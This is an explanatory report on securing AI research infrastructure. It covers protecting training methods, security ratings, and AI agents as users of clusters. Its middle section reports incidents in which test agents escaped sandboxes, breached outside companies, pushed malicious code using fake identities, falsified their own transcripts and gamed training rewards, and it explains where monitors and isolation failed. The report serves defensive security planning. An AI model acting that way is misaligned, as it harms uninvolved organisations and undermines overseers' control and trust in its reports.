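Network devices can do little to stop people from sharing ideas in person. In its study of what it calls algorithmic insights, RAND identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain research methods. The experts it consulted rated human intelligence threats and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many leaks begin without an attacker, when employees reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks.

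The losses can be large. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Over a year this multiplies the value of a computer by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8.

By that measure, a rival whose methods are one year behind needs almost three times as many accelerators to get the same result, and stealing the newer methods would remove that difference. The figure is an average over a long period, and much of the progress came from published research, which rivals could use without stealing anything.

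RAND grades protection for methods on a separate five-level scale that builds on its scale for weights. A developer first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels can differ. In RAND's example, a developer aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

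### Need-to-know access

Compartmentalisation is the central principle at RAND's higher levels. It means that each person learns only what their work requires, so that few people, and few devices, hold the complete picture. Suppose that everyone who knows a method has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. With n such people, the chance of at least one leak is

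1 − 0.995ⁿ.

For 500 people this is 92%. For 20 people it is about 10%.

This calculation omits the harm secrecy does to research. A group of 100 researchers contains 4,950 pairs who might compare notes. If managers divide the group into five separate teams of 20, only 950 of those pairs remain. Teams then repeat each other's failed experiments, and nobody outside a team can spot its mistakes. RAND expects security and productivity to conflict more over methods than over weights, because protecting methods restricts much more of the working day.

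A rough calculation helps to show when the restrictions are worth it. Suppose that a developer is L months ahead of its rivals, that secrecy slows its research by a fraction s, and that a leak would hand over the whole lead. Over one year secrecy costs 12s months of progress. It pays for itself if it reduces the chance of such a leak by more than

12s / L.

For a developer 12 months ahead, a 20% slowdown is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 20 percentage points. A developer only three months ahead would need a cut of 80 points, which is hardly realistic. Strict secrecy therefore makes more commercial sense for a clear leader than for a company in a close race. This calculation does not include harm to others. RAND warns that some methods might make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain. If so, even a company with no lead would have a reason to protect those methods.

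### Chat, documents and meetings

Internal chat is often the easiest place to start improving security. In many companies a new employee can search years of discussion on the first day, and so can anyone who steals that employee's login. Separate channels for sensitive projects, with membership that ends when someone leaves the project, would limit what each login can reach and take little effort to set up. Deleting old messages also helps, but a team should first copy useful results into a document so they aren't lost.

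Documents need labels that determine who may open them. RAND introduces formal data classification at level 3, together with insider-threat programmes and network segmentation. A company could let all its researchers see that a method works and what it achieves, so that they can build on the result, while restricting the recipe to the team that uses it. Search tools and AI assistants must follow the same permissions as the person using them, because an assistant that can read everything may summarise a restricted document for someone not allowed to open it.

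Meetings are harder to control. Phones can record them, automatic transcripts end up in shared folders, and RAND lists visible screens among the ways methods leak. The SL5 Standard bans cameras, microphones, video conferencing and all wireless devices from Red Zones. Since every terminal on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, researchers at two sites could not discuss protected work by video from their desks. They would have to write to each other over the protected network or travel to meet.

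The rules on escorts would make this stricter still. Read literally, they would require a researcher with SenL-4 clearance to have an escort in their own office. A developer could give more researchers the highest clearance, but that would weaken the idea of reserving it for a few weight custodians. Thiergart and colleagues don't resolve this problem, which is likely to matter more to researchers than anything about encryptors.

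Less drastic measures suit most organisations. Staff can hold sensitive discussions in a room without phones, and a colleague can check conference talks and papers before they are presented or published. A university group whose purpose is to publish has little reason to go further, except for work under a licence or with personal data. For that work, it can restrict only the few documents and channels involved.

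## AI agents as users of the infrastructure

AI agents may now have access to documents and datasets that a developer restricts to one team. These agents are models that work through a task over many steps by running code and using other programs. An agent may edit training code, start a job on the cluster, read the results and try again. Other agents run on the cluster because the developer is still training or testing them.

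Each AI agent needs credentials and a machine, so the operator has to manage agents as users. Many of the controls for people, such as reference checks and escorted access to racks, don't work for agents.

### Many fast users on one service

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a set of cybersecurity tests, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact their report, but they say they noted any important redactions.

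The tests ran in sandboxes, restricted environments meant to keep an agent away from other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, to measure what the agents could do, the company had left out the safeguards it applies to released models. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but many could reach the same internal service for software packages, which connected the runs to one another and to the internet.

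Agents began leaving messages for each other on a shared service in May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed this in late May, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. The service collapsed under the agents' activity on 4 July. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The company rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had internet access and a new place to leave messages. The rebuild had fixed particular weaknesses, but separate runs were still connected to one service.

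Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one system to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert that day led the company to investigate. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

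The shared service mattered so much because agents could use it to pass on discoveries. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 finds a particular weakness by itself. Among 10,000 fully separate agents, about ten would find it. If the agents can leave notes for each other, the first discovery may reach all the rest. What they leave can also remain available after a run ends. On 19 July, material that earlier agents had left in the package service helped a different model regain administrator control.

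### Identities and permissions

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service. A shared credential makes logs much less useful, because they don't identify which workload made a request. Revoking it also interrupts everyone who uses it. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads after the July outage.

Each run should instead have its own identity. When a run starts, the scheduler could issue a signed credential listing the model, the task and the person responsible. Every service could then check the signature and record the run's identity. If an agent starts helpers, each helper should get an identity linked to the agent's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related measure that requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company has also reduced the number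 of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

It is tempting to let an agent use a researcher's account, but the agent then gets access to everything the researcher can reach. A safer rule is

agent's permissions = person's permissions ∩ task's permissions,

where ∩ means that a permission must be on both lists. A researcher might be allowed to read 40 datasets and start jobs on 512 accelerators. An agent comparing two settings for a small model might need one dataset, one output folder and eight accelerators for six hours. Its credential should cover only these and expire after the six hours. Where a change needs two approvals, an agent should never count as one of the two people.

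Some API keys should never enter the sandbox where an agent runs. Anthropic, for example, asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. A small program outside the environment can add the key to each permitted request, so the agent can use the model without being able to copy the key.

Narrow permissions cover only the credentials the operator issues. The agents in the July breach also used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and no permission system at OpenAI could have made those expire. The operator can address that risk only by controlling what the agent can reach.

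### Sandboxes and separate services

An operator can block all network traffic from a sandbox by default and allow only the destinations the task needs. The operator must also check where those destinations can connect. If a sandbox can reach a package service that can reach the internet, the sandbox may have an indirect route to the internet, even though no rule allows it to connect directly.

OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct access was not enough. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster. Technical controls also prevent these workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that keeps copies of web content. Anthropic reports that its clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that it has retired some shared internal services. Both descriptions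 come from the companies themselves, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's repairs.

Operators can separate services without copying everything. If 10,000 runs each needed their own copy of a 50 GB package collection, the copies would take up 500 TB. A single read-only collection shared by every run takes up 50 GB, and it is much harder for runs to pass messages through than one they can change. Even with read-only access, a complicated service may store traces of its users' requests where other users can see them. Each high-risk run should therefore have its own small instance of the service, which the operator deletes when the run ends.

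Under these restrictions, an agent that cannot download a missing library may fail at a task it could otherwise do, and the result then understates its ability. Testers can reduce this problem by collecting the necessary tools in advance and checking that the task is possible with them. This also removes one reason for agents to discuss tasks with each other. In OpenAI's test, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked.

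### Logs, monitors and stopping a run

Logs are reliable only if the user they describe cannot change them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false records of some of the agent's actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though the two investigations may have examined different records. The safest course is to record commands and network traffic outside the sandbox, store the records where agents can't reach them, and compare them with the agent's own transcript.

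A monitor can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI was not using such monitors on the tests in July. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, though it has improved its monitoring since the incident and knew what to look for. But when Anthropic tried one of its monitors on transcripts of its own incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious one. Operators should therefore also watch network traffic and changes to accounts, because doing so does not depend on interpreting an agent's reasoning.

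Alerts are useful only if someone is allowed to act on them. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In that time, 700 agents each taking one action a minute would take another 21,000 actions. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a run automatically if nobody responds.

To stop a run, the operator has to end the program, revoke its credentials, cut its network connections, freeze its machines and save the evidence. Someone must then look for anything the run created elsewhere. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models mainly responsible, but it found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

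Operators can find such gaps in advance with a drill. They could start a harmless run that creates a few helper jobs and accounts, tell the night shift to stop it, and measure how long it takes until the run, jobs and accounts are all gone.

### Outside evaluators' environments

Developers also send their models to outside specialists, who test them in their own sandboxes. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but the environments were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

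The first search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other case as severe.

| Claude model | Runs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems |
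| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application, then stopped |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them. Each company seems to have relied on the other to get the configuration right. A contract should state who makes these checks, but the developer should repeat them. One useful check is to try to reach a harmless outside machine from inside the sandbox before every test, and to cancel the test if the connection succeeds.

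Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a common set of practices. Testers must confirm that the sandbox is closed, make sure each task has a solution, and run a monitor that can end the test. They must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the sandbox, while the statement becomes false and may mislead the agent. OpenAI promised to recommend controls for its outside testers in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

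Earlier guidance focused on what people might do with their access. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and set out seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. They rate these risks for six kinds of access, from asking a model questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure. An evaluator who only asks questions needs far fewer controls than one who can examine the weights, and all access should expire. None of the seven risks specifically covers an agent attacking someone uninvolved in the test, so evaluators need a separate set of protections for other people in addition to those for the model.

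### When internet access is deliberate

In a third case, the network worked as the testers intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a simulated break-in 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In its *Incident Report* of August 2026, AISI counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test in ten of the runs.

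Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, but it did not fully isolate the runs from each other, because some agents left public messages and accounts online that agents in later runs used.

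AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI blames itself for not reconsidering open internet access as models improved, and for having no monitor designed to watch the test live. It is now adding finer network controls and will require staff to justify any internet access. A list of approved download sites would have served the original purpose with far less risk. Approved sites can still be a problem if they let visitors post, so the tester should block uploads or copy the tools in beforehand.

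### Would better isolation have been enough?

Faults of isolation, configuration and conduct all contributed to these incidents, in different proportions.

| Incident | Isolation | Configuration | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A tested sandbox failed, and a shared service connected the runs | Many tasks may have had no solution | Agents attacked outside systems and drew others in |
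| Anthropic | The sandbox was open to the internet | The outside partner's set-up did not match the instructions | Agents attacked real companies despite signs that they were real |
| AISI | The sandbox held, with the internet open by choice | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Agents tried to deceive real people |

The argument that failed isolation was to blame is strongest for Anthropic's incidents. If the environments had been offline as intended, the agents could have attacked only simulated machines. On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later retreated from that explanation.

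Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but by 9 September it also saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether their targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also replayed parts of the transcripts with changes. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the internal research model stopped by itself, but that model carried on in most replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

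On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published further findings on Mythos 5's attack on the software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The network settings can't explain such a large difference under similar conditions.

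OpenAI also blames both its safeguards and its models. Its review found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent or more serious during training, in some cases because the model had been rewarded for them. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products. This preliminary result suggests that a model's conduct depends partly on its set-up.

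Isolation is still the first thing for an operator to fix, because it can be tested before a run without predicting how a model will behave. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. But the three cases needed different improvements to isolation. Irregular needed to correct a setting in its environment. OpenAI's environment had to withstand agents that could find flaws nobody knew about, which is far harder to guarantee. AISI would have had to remove some of the access its test was designed to include.

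Newer models may behave better. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved through training or because they can detect tests. If they improved because they can detect tests, good results would be weak evidence of how they behave on real systems. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently but does not appear to have published its findings.

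An agent's conduct matters most when it does ordinary research work. A test agent can often work offline, but an agent that improves training code has to read that code, start jobs and change files that other people use. The operator can limit the damage the agent can do by granting narrow permissions and requiring human approval for important changes, but can't isolate the agent from the systems it works on.

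## Matching security requirements to a project

Few projects need as much isolation and monitoring as a test of an AI agent's hacking ability. A student and a frontier developer may train on the same kind of accelerator, but if their model weights were stolen, the student would lose almost nothing, while the developer could lose its lead. The operator has to decide which protections each project gets. It can do this in seven steps, which largely follow the procedure US federal agencies use, with an addition for AI in step 3.

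1. List the project's assets, including data, weights, methods, credentials and computing time.
2. Rate the harm if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. Identify the likely attackers, and ask what harm the project itself could do to outsiders.
4. Choose the baseline, or standard set of controls, that fits the rating.
5. Adapt the baseline to the system and the project.
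6. Place the project in a part of the infrastructure that provides those controls.
7. Review the result when the project changes.

### Rating the possible harm

The ratings come from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199.

| Rating | Effect on the organisation | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It works noticeably less well, with minor damage or financial loss | Minor |
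| Moderate | It works significantly less well, with significant damage or loss | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | It cannot perform one or more of its main functions, or suffers major loss | Severe, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

Each asset gets separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement agency rates its most sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. In another, public information on a web server needs no confidentiality but gets moderate ratings for integrity and availability. Public training data would get similar ratings.

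FIPS 199 gives no figures for "minor" or "significant". A loss of $1 million might be minor for a large developer and ruinous for a small laboratory, so two tenants could rate the same loss differently. An operator can prevent this by publishing its own thresholds, with examples, and checking tenants' ratings against them.

The ratings also leave out how likely an attack is, so a set of patient records gets the same rating whether or not anyone has tried to steal it.

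### The highest rating wins

A system takes the highest rating of anything on it, a rule known as the high-water mark. If a system holds n assets with confidentiality ratings c₁ to cₙ, then

C = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

and the ratings for integrity (I) and availability (A) work the same way. The overall rating is the highest of the three, max(C, I, A), and it determines the baseline.

The last step can seem excessive. A public weather model that must never go offline could get a high rating for availability alone, and its operator would then start from strict confidentiality controls too. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) justifies this on the grounds that a failure in one of the three goals usually ends up affecting the others. On a cluster, for example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password to read files can usually alter or delete them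 as well. The argument is weaker for accidents such as power cuts, which stop a job without revealing anything. US national security systems instead follow CNSSI 1253, which keeps the three ratings separate.

On a shared cluster, the high-water mark means that one project with a high rating can raise the requirements for everyone. Suppose that the controls for a moderate rating add 10% to the cost of each machine and those for a high rating add 40%. A cluster has 1,000 machines, and its high-rated projects need only 50 of them. Protecting the whole cluster at the high level would cost as much as 400 extra machines. Putting the high-rated projects in a separate enclave would cost

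50 × 0.4 + 950 × 0.1 = 115

machines, plus the enclave's own storage and network equipment. The enclave also spares the other tenants restrictions that would slow them down.

This saving depends on keeping the enclave separate from the general cluster. Under FIPS 199, passwords, encryption keys and network settings need as much protection as the most sensitive user data on the system. If the enclave and the general cluster share administrator accounts, those accounts need the high level of protection, and so does every machine from which an attacker could take them over. The operator must either give the enclave its own management zone or protect the shared zone at the high level.

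The high-water mark also does not reflect the number of projects. A cluster with two hundred projects rated moderate is still rated moderate, although an intruder who took over the cluster could harm all of them at once. The operator should therefore rate the loss of the whole cluster as well as the loss of each project.

### From the rating to a baseline

NIST has one baseline of security controls each for low, moderate and high ratings. For all three, NIST assumes a general-purpose, networked system with several users, some of whom must not see each other's information. These assumptions fit a research cluster well.

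NIST lists several conditions that none of its three baselines addresses, including insider threats, attackers who already have a long-term presence in the system, and information that needs special protection by law. If any of these apply, the organisation will probably need extra controls. Even a system that meets the high baseline may therefore be poorly protected against a state that has recruited an employee. RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale starts from the attacker instead, so the two methods work best together. An organisation can choose a baseline according to the possible harm, then add controls for the attackers it is likely to face.

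Next the organisation adapts the baseline, a step NIST calls tailoring. It can drop controls that don't apply, replace impractical ones with alternatives, and fill in details such as how long an idle session may stay open. It must record a reason for every control it removes, and a responsible official must approve the plan. It can't remove controls that the law requires.

A project also doesn't have to provide every control itself. NIST uses the term "common controls" for protections that several systems inherit, such as a guarded building or a central login service. The moderate baseline has 287 controls. If an operator provided 230 of them for 100 projects, each project would have to implement only the other 57, and the total would be 5,930 implementations instead of 28,700. But one broken common control exposes every project that relies on it. Each project must also check that an inherited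 control is strong enough, because a login service built for moderate projects may not be adequate for a high-rated one.

### NIST's overlay for supercomputers

An overlay does much of this tailoring in advance for one kind of system. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234, 2026) starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, including those that train AI models. The public draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) has 288 controls, the baseline's 287 plus a limit on simultaneous sessions, and leaves 228 of them unchanged. The draft also makes several allowances for performance.

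**Logging.** When a job starts on 64 machines, each may record the same event. Guo and colleagues let operators remove duplicates and record fewer events if the added risk is tolerable, but warn against cutting records of administrators' actions. They give the most detailed logging to the management zone, followed by the access zone, with lower priority for storage and computing. This order makes sense for ordinary research jobs, but when testing AI agents, the operator should log much more in the computing zone because agents mainly act there.

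Ordinary office systems often make users log in again after a set time. Guo and colleagues note that supercomputer operators often remove this time limit because an interruption could break a long file transfer or leave a job hanging. To reduce the risk, they suggest locking the user's screen and using programs that keep a job running after its owner disconnects. Administrators in the management zone must still log in again periodically. A screen lock does not help if an intruder has taken over the session remotely, so operators should be able to end suspicious sessions at once.

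**Malware scans.** One scanner reading 10 GB per second would take about 28 hours to check a petabyte of files. If 500 machines each scanned that same petabyte, they would read 500 petabytes in total. Guo and colleagues therefore say regular scans of large file systems are often infeasible. They prefer to check programs as they run, and they rely on malware protection on users' own computers to check files before they reach the cluster. AI projects often download models and datasets directly from the internet, so these files miss the check on users' computers. The operator can check them by scanning everything in the quarantine area for outside training data.

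Guo and colleagues also let operators scan only one of many identical machines. Operators can omit emergency power for the computing zone too, because an interrupted job can restart without affecting its results. These are sensible savings for a university, although a commercial tenant with a deadline might want the backup power.

The overlay has two limits for shared AI infrastructure. First, Guo and colleagues say a system with several tenants may need its own overlay, which the operator could develop from theirs. Second, the moderate baseline is too weak a starting point for a frontier training site. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the high baseline for such a site, and wants operators to treat the management network as the most sensitive part of the system and checkpoint storage as highly privileged.

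NIST is working on separate overlays for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers. In early 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. Until the overlay for developers is ready, a frontier developer has to combine the high baseline with RAND's controls or the draft SL5 Standard.

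### Four projects on one scale

The following ratings are for four hypothetical projects. A real operator might reasonably choose others.

| | Student tuning an open model on public data | Hospital research with patient records | Frontier training run | Cyber-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate |
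| Availability | Low | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Overall rating | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Little | Little during research | Large if someone steals the model | Large if the agent escapes |
| Likely attackers | Amateurs, opportunistic criminals | Criminal groups, curious insiders | States, competitors, insiders | States, criminals, the tested agent |
| Placement | General part of a shared cluster | Enclave with whole machines for each project | Dedicated cluster with a Weight Enclave | Disposable virtual machines on an isolated cluster |
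| Network access | Package mirror and approved download sites | No internet; staff check imports and exports | No outside connection, or a hardware cap on outbound data | None by default; tools copied in beforehand |
| Staff access | Student, supervisor and ordinary administrators | Named researchers and a few trained administrators | Vetted staff; two people for any action on weights | Test team, with someone on call who can stop the run |

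The student's project needs little protection because anyone can download the original model and the data. The student's account must still be secure, since an intruder could use the account to mine cryptocurrency or attack other users. FIPS 199 likewise allows a confidentiality rating of "not applicable" for public data but never for a whole system. The student will probably get stronger protection than the project needs, because most controls on a cluster rated moderate apply to every user.

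The hospital's ratings depend on how it will use the model. In research, an altered record could spoil a study but would not directly lead to wrong treatment. If doctors later rely on the model to choose doses, an error could kill someone, so the integrity rating becomes high. Very sensitive records, such as those from a psychiatric clinic, might also justify a high confidentiality rating from the start. Privacy law may require further controls whatever the rating.

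The frontier run's moderate availability rating depends on having good checkpoints and enough money to absorb a delay. A company whose survival depends on releasing the model by a certain date should rate availability as high. The overall rating would be the same, but the company would have a stronger reason to buy backup power and spare machines.

The federal ratings measure the damage if someone harms the project, so they do not cover the main danger of the cyber evaluation, which is harm to outsiders. If the evaluators reach the model through the developer's service, store no weights, and test only publicly known flaws, the project could get a low rating even though its agent might break into another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The operator should therefore rate possible harm to outsiders separately and base the network rules on that rating. In the table, the confidentiality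 rating is high because the evaluation may produce working attacks on real software.

### How public programmes sort projects

Public computing programmes generally use simpler categories. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched with other agencies and companies in January 2024, divided research by sensitivity. NAIRR Open supports open research. NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, supports research that needs extra privacy and security. The student's project would belong in NAIRR Open and the hospital's in NAIRR Secure.

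Applicants can easily understand this division, and it puts sensitive projects in separate facilities, which makes sense under the high-water mark. It is less helpful for evaluations like the cyber one, which need a third category. An environment designed to keep patient records private may not be able to contain an agent that looks for weaknesses in it, and an agent that escaped would be close to the records.

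EuroHPC, which provides Europe's public supercomputers, sorts companies' applications to its AI Factories mainly by how much computing time they need. "Playground" access is for newcomers, "fast lane" access for medium-sized projects, and large-scale access for the largest. This helps allocate machines fairly and quickly, but computing time is a poor guide to security needs. The hospital could tune its model on eight accelerators and still need more protection than a physics simulation on 800. Computing time is a better warning sign for general-purpose models, because larger runs are more likely to produce dangerous capabilities.

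### Security tiers in developers' frameworks

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers set capability thresholds and promise stronger security when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, and nine define capability thresholds.

Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, links security requirements to a model's capabilities most clearly. It recommends security level 2 for a model that gives significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, level 3 for one that greatly speeds up AI research, and level 4 for one that can automate that research. The levels follow RAND's scale. Google DeepMind adds that the whole field must adopt level 4, presumably because one company's precautions achieve little if a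 thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere.

Other companies set different levels of protection for similar capabilities. Microsoft promises to secure any model with a high risk in a tracked area, including cyberattacks, against most cybercrime groups and insiders. This is close to RAND's SL3, one level above what Google DeepMind recommends for its first cyber threshold. The thresholds are similar enough, though not identical, to suggest that the companies disagree about how much protection such a model needs.

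The same security level number can also mean different things in different frameworks. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, wants its security level 2 to make theft highly unlikely even for state-sponsored groups, whereas RAND's SL2 covers only opportunistic professionals. A tenant comparing two providers should ask which attackers each provider's level covers rather than compare the numbers.

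These frameworks also change often. METR's comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with a policy built around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Capability tiers and federal ratings each cover something the other may miss. The hospital's small model would not reach any of the capability thresholds, but its patient records still need protection. An AI company could rate its new model by its training cost and overlook that a thief could use the model to make weapons. An operator can rate a project both ways and apply the stricter result.

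### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also ties security to capability. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities, so the company has to think about the next threshold before the model reaches it.

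Commitment 6 of the Code requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life. The company must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account the model's current and expected capabilities. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little new capability by stealing it.

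The Code gives companies more discretion than the federal procedure gives agencies. A federal agency with a moderate system starts from 287 controls and must justify each one it removes, while a company under the Code first chooses a goal and then shows that its measures meet it. The Code's approach is more flexible for unusual systems but makes companies harder to compare. The duty falls on the company that provides the model, so if it trains on a rented cluster, it needs a contract that requires the protections it has promised and evidence that the operator provides them.

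California takes a similar approach in its law SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they define capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they decide whether a model has reached them.

### Rating a model before training

A capability threshold is difficult to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The developer has to choose a building, a network and a security level before training, but can only test the model's abilities once there is a model to test. By then, dozens of checkpoints may already be on storage with weaker protection than the threshold requires.

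OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly addresses this by covering models that have reached its highest threshold, Critical, and models that the company expects to reach it. Such models need extra security during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model in that area. A forecast before training would have given the company more time to prepare.

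Developers can forecast a large model's abilities from smaller ones, though some abilities improve suddenly. They should also allow for the time it takes to build the protections. If a measured ability doubles every d months and the protections take L months to build, work should start when a model reaches

T × 2^(−L/d),

where T is the threshold. With L = 12, the upper end of RAND's estimate for SL3, and d = 6, the developer should start at a quarter of the threshold. If the ability grows faster than expected, even this is too late, so a cautious developer would start earlier.

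Another option is to give every large run the rating of the most dangerous model it could plausibly produce. Whether this is worth the cost depends on more than the most likely outcome. Suppose that there is a probability p that the model turns out to be dangerous, that better security reduces the chance of theft by q, and that a theft would cause harm worth H. The extra protection is worthwhile if it costs less than

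p × q × H.

If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, better security would reduce the risk of theft by five percentage points, and the potential harm is $2 billion, the developer should be willing to spend up to $10 million. All three numbers are hard to estimate, and the developer may leave out harm to other people when it calculates H. Still, the formula shows that a model's probably being safe is not a sufficient reason for weak security.

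A developer that is unsure how much security a training run needs can start it in an upgradable enclave and test checkpoints along the way. This works for controls such as stricter access rules or a lower outbound cap. It doesn't work well for shielded walls or special chips, which the developer has to choose before the run begins.

### Too much protection and too little

Too much protection wastes money and slows research. It can also weaken security if people avoid the protected system. If the student in the example had to wait two weeks for approval of every package, they might rent a machine elsewhere with a personal credit card. That would do little harm with public data, but a hospital researcher who did the same could expose the data of thousands of patients.

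In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. They recommend proportionality, which means matching requirements to an organisation's level of risk and its capacity to meet them.

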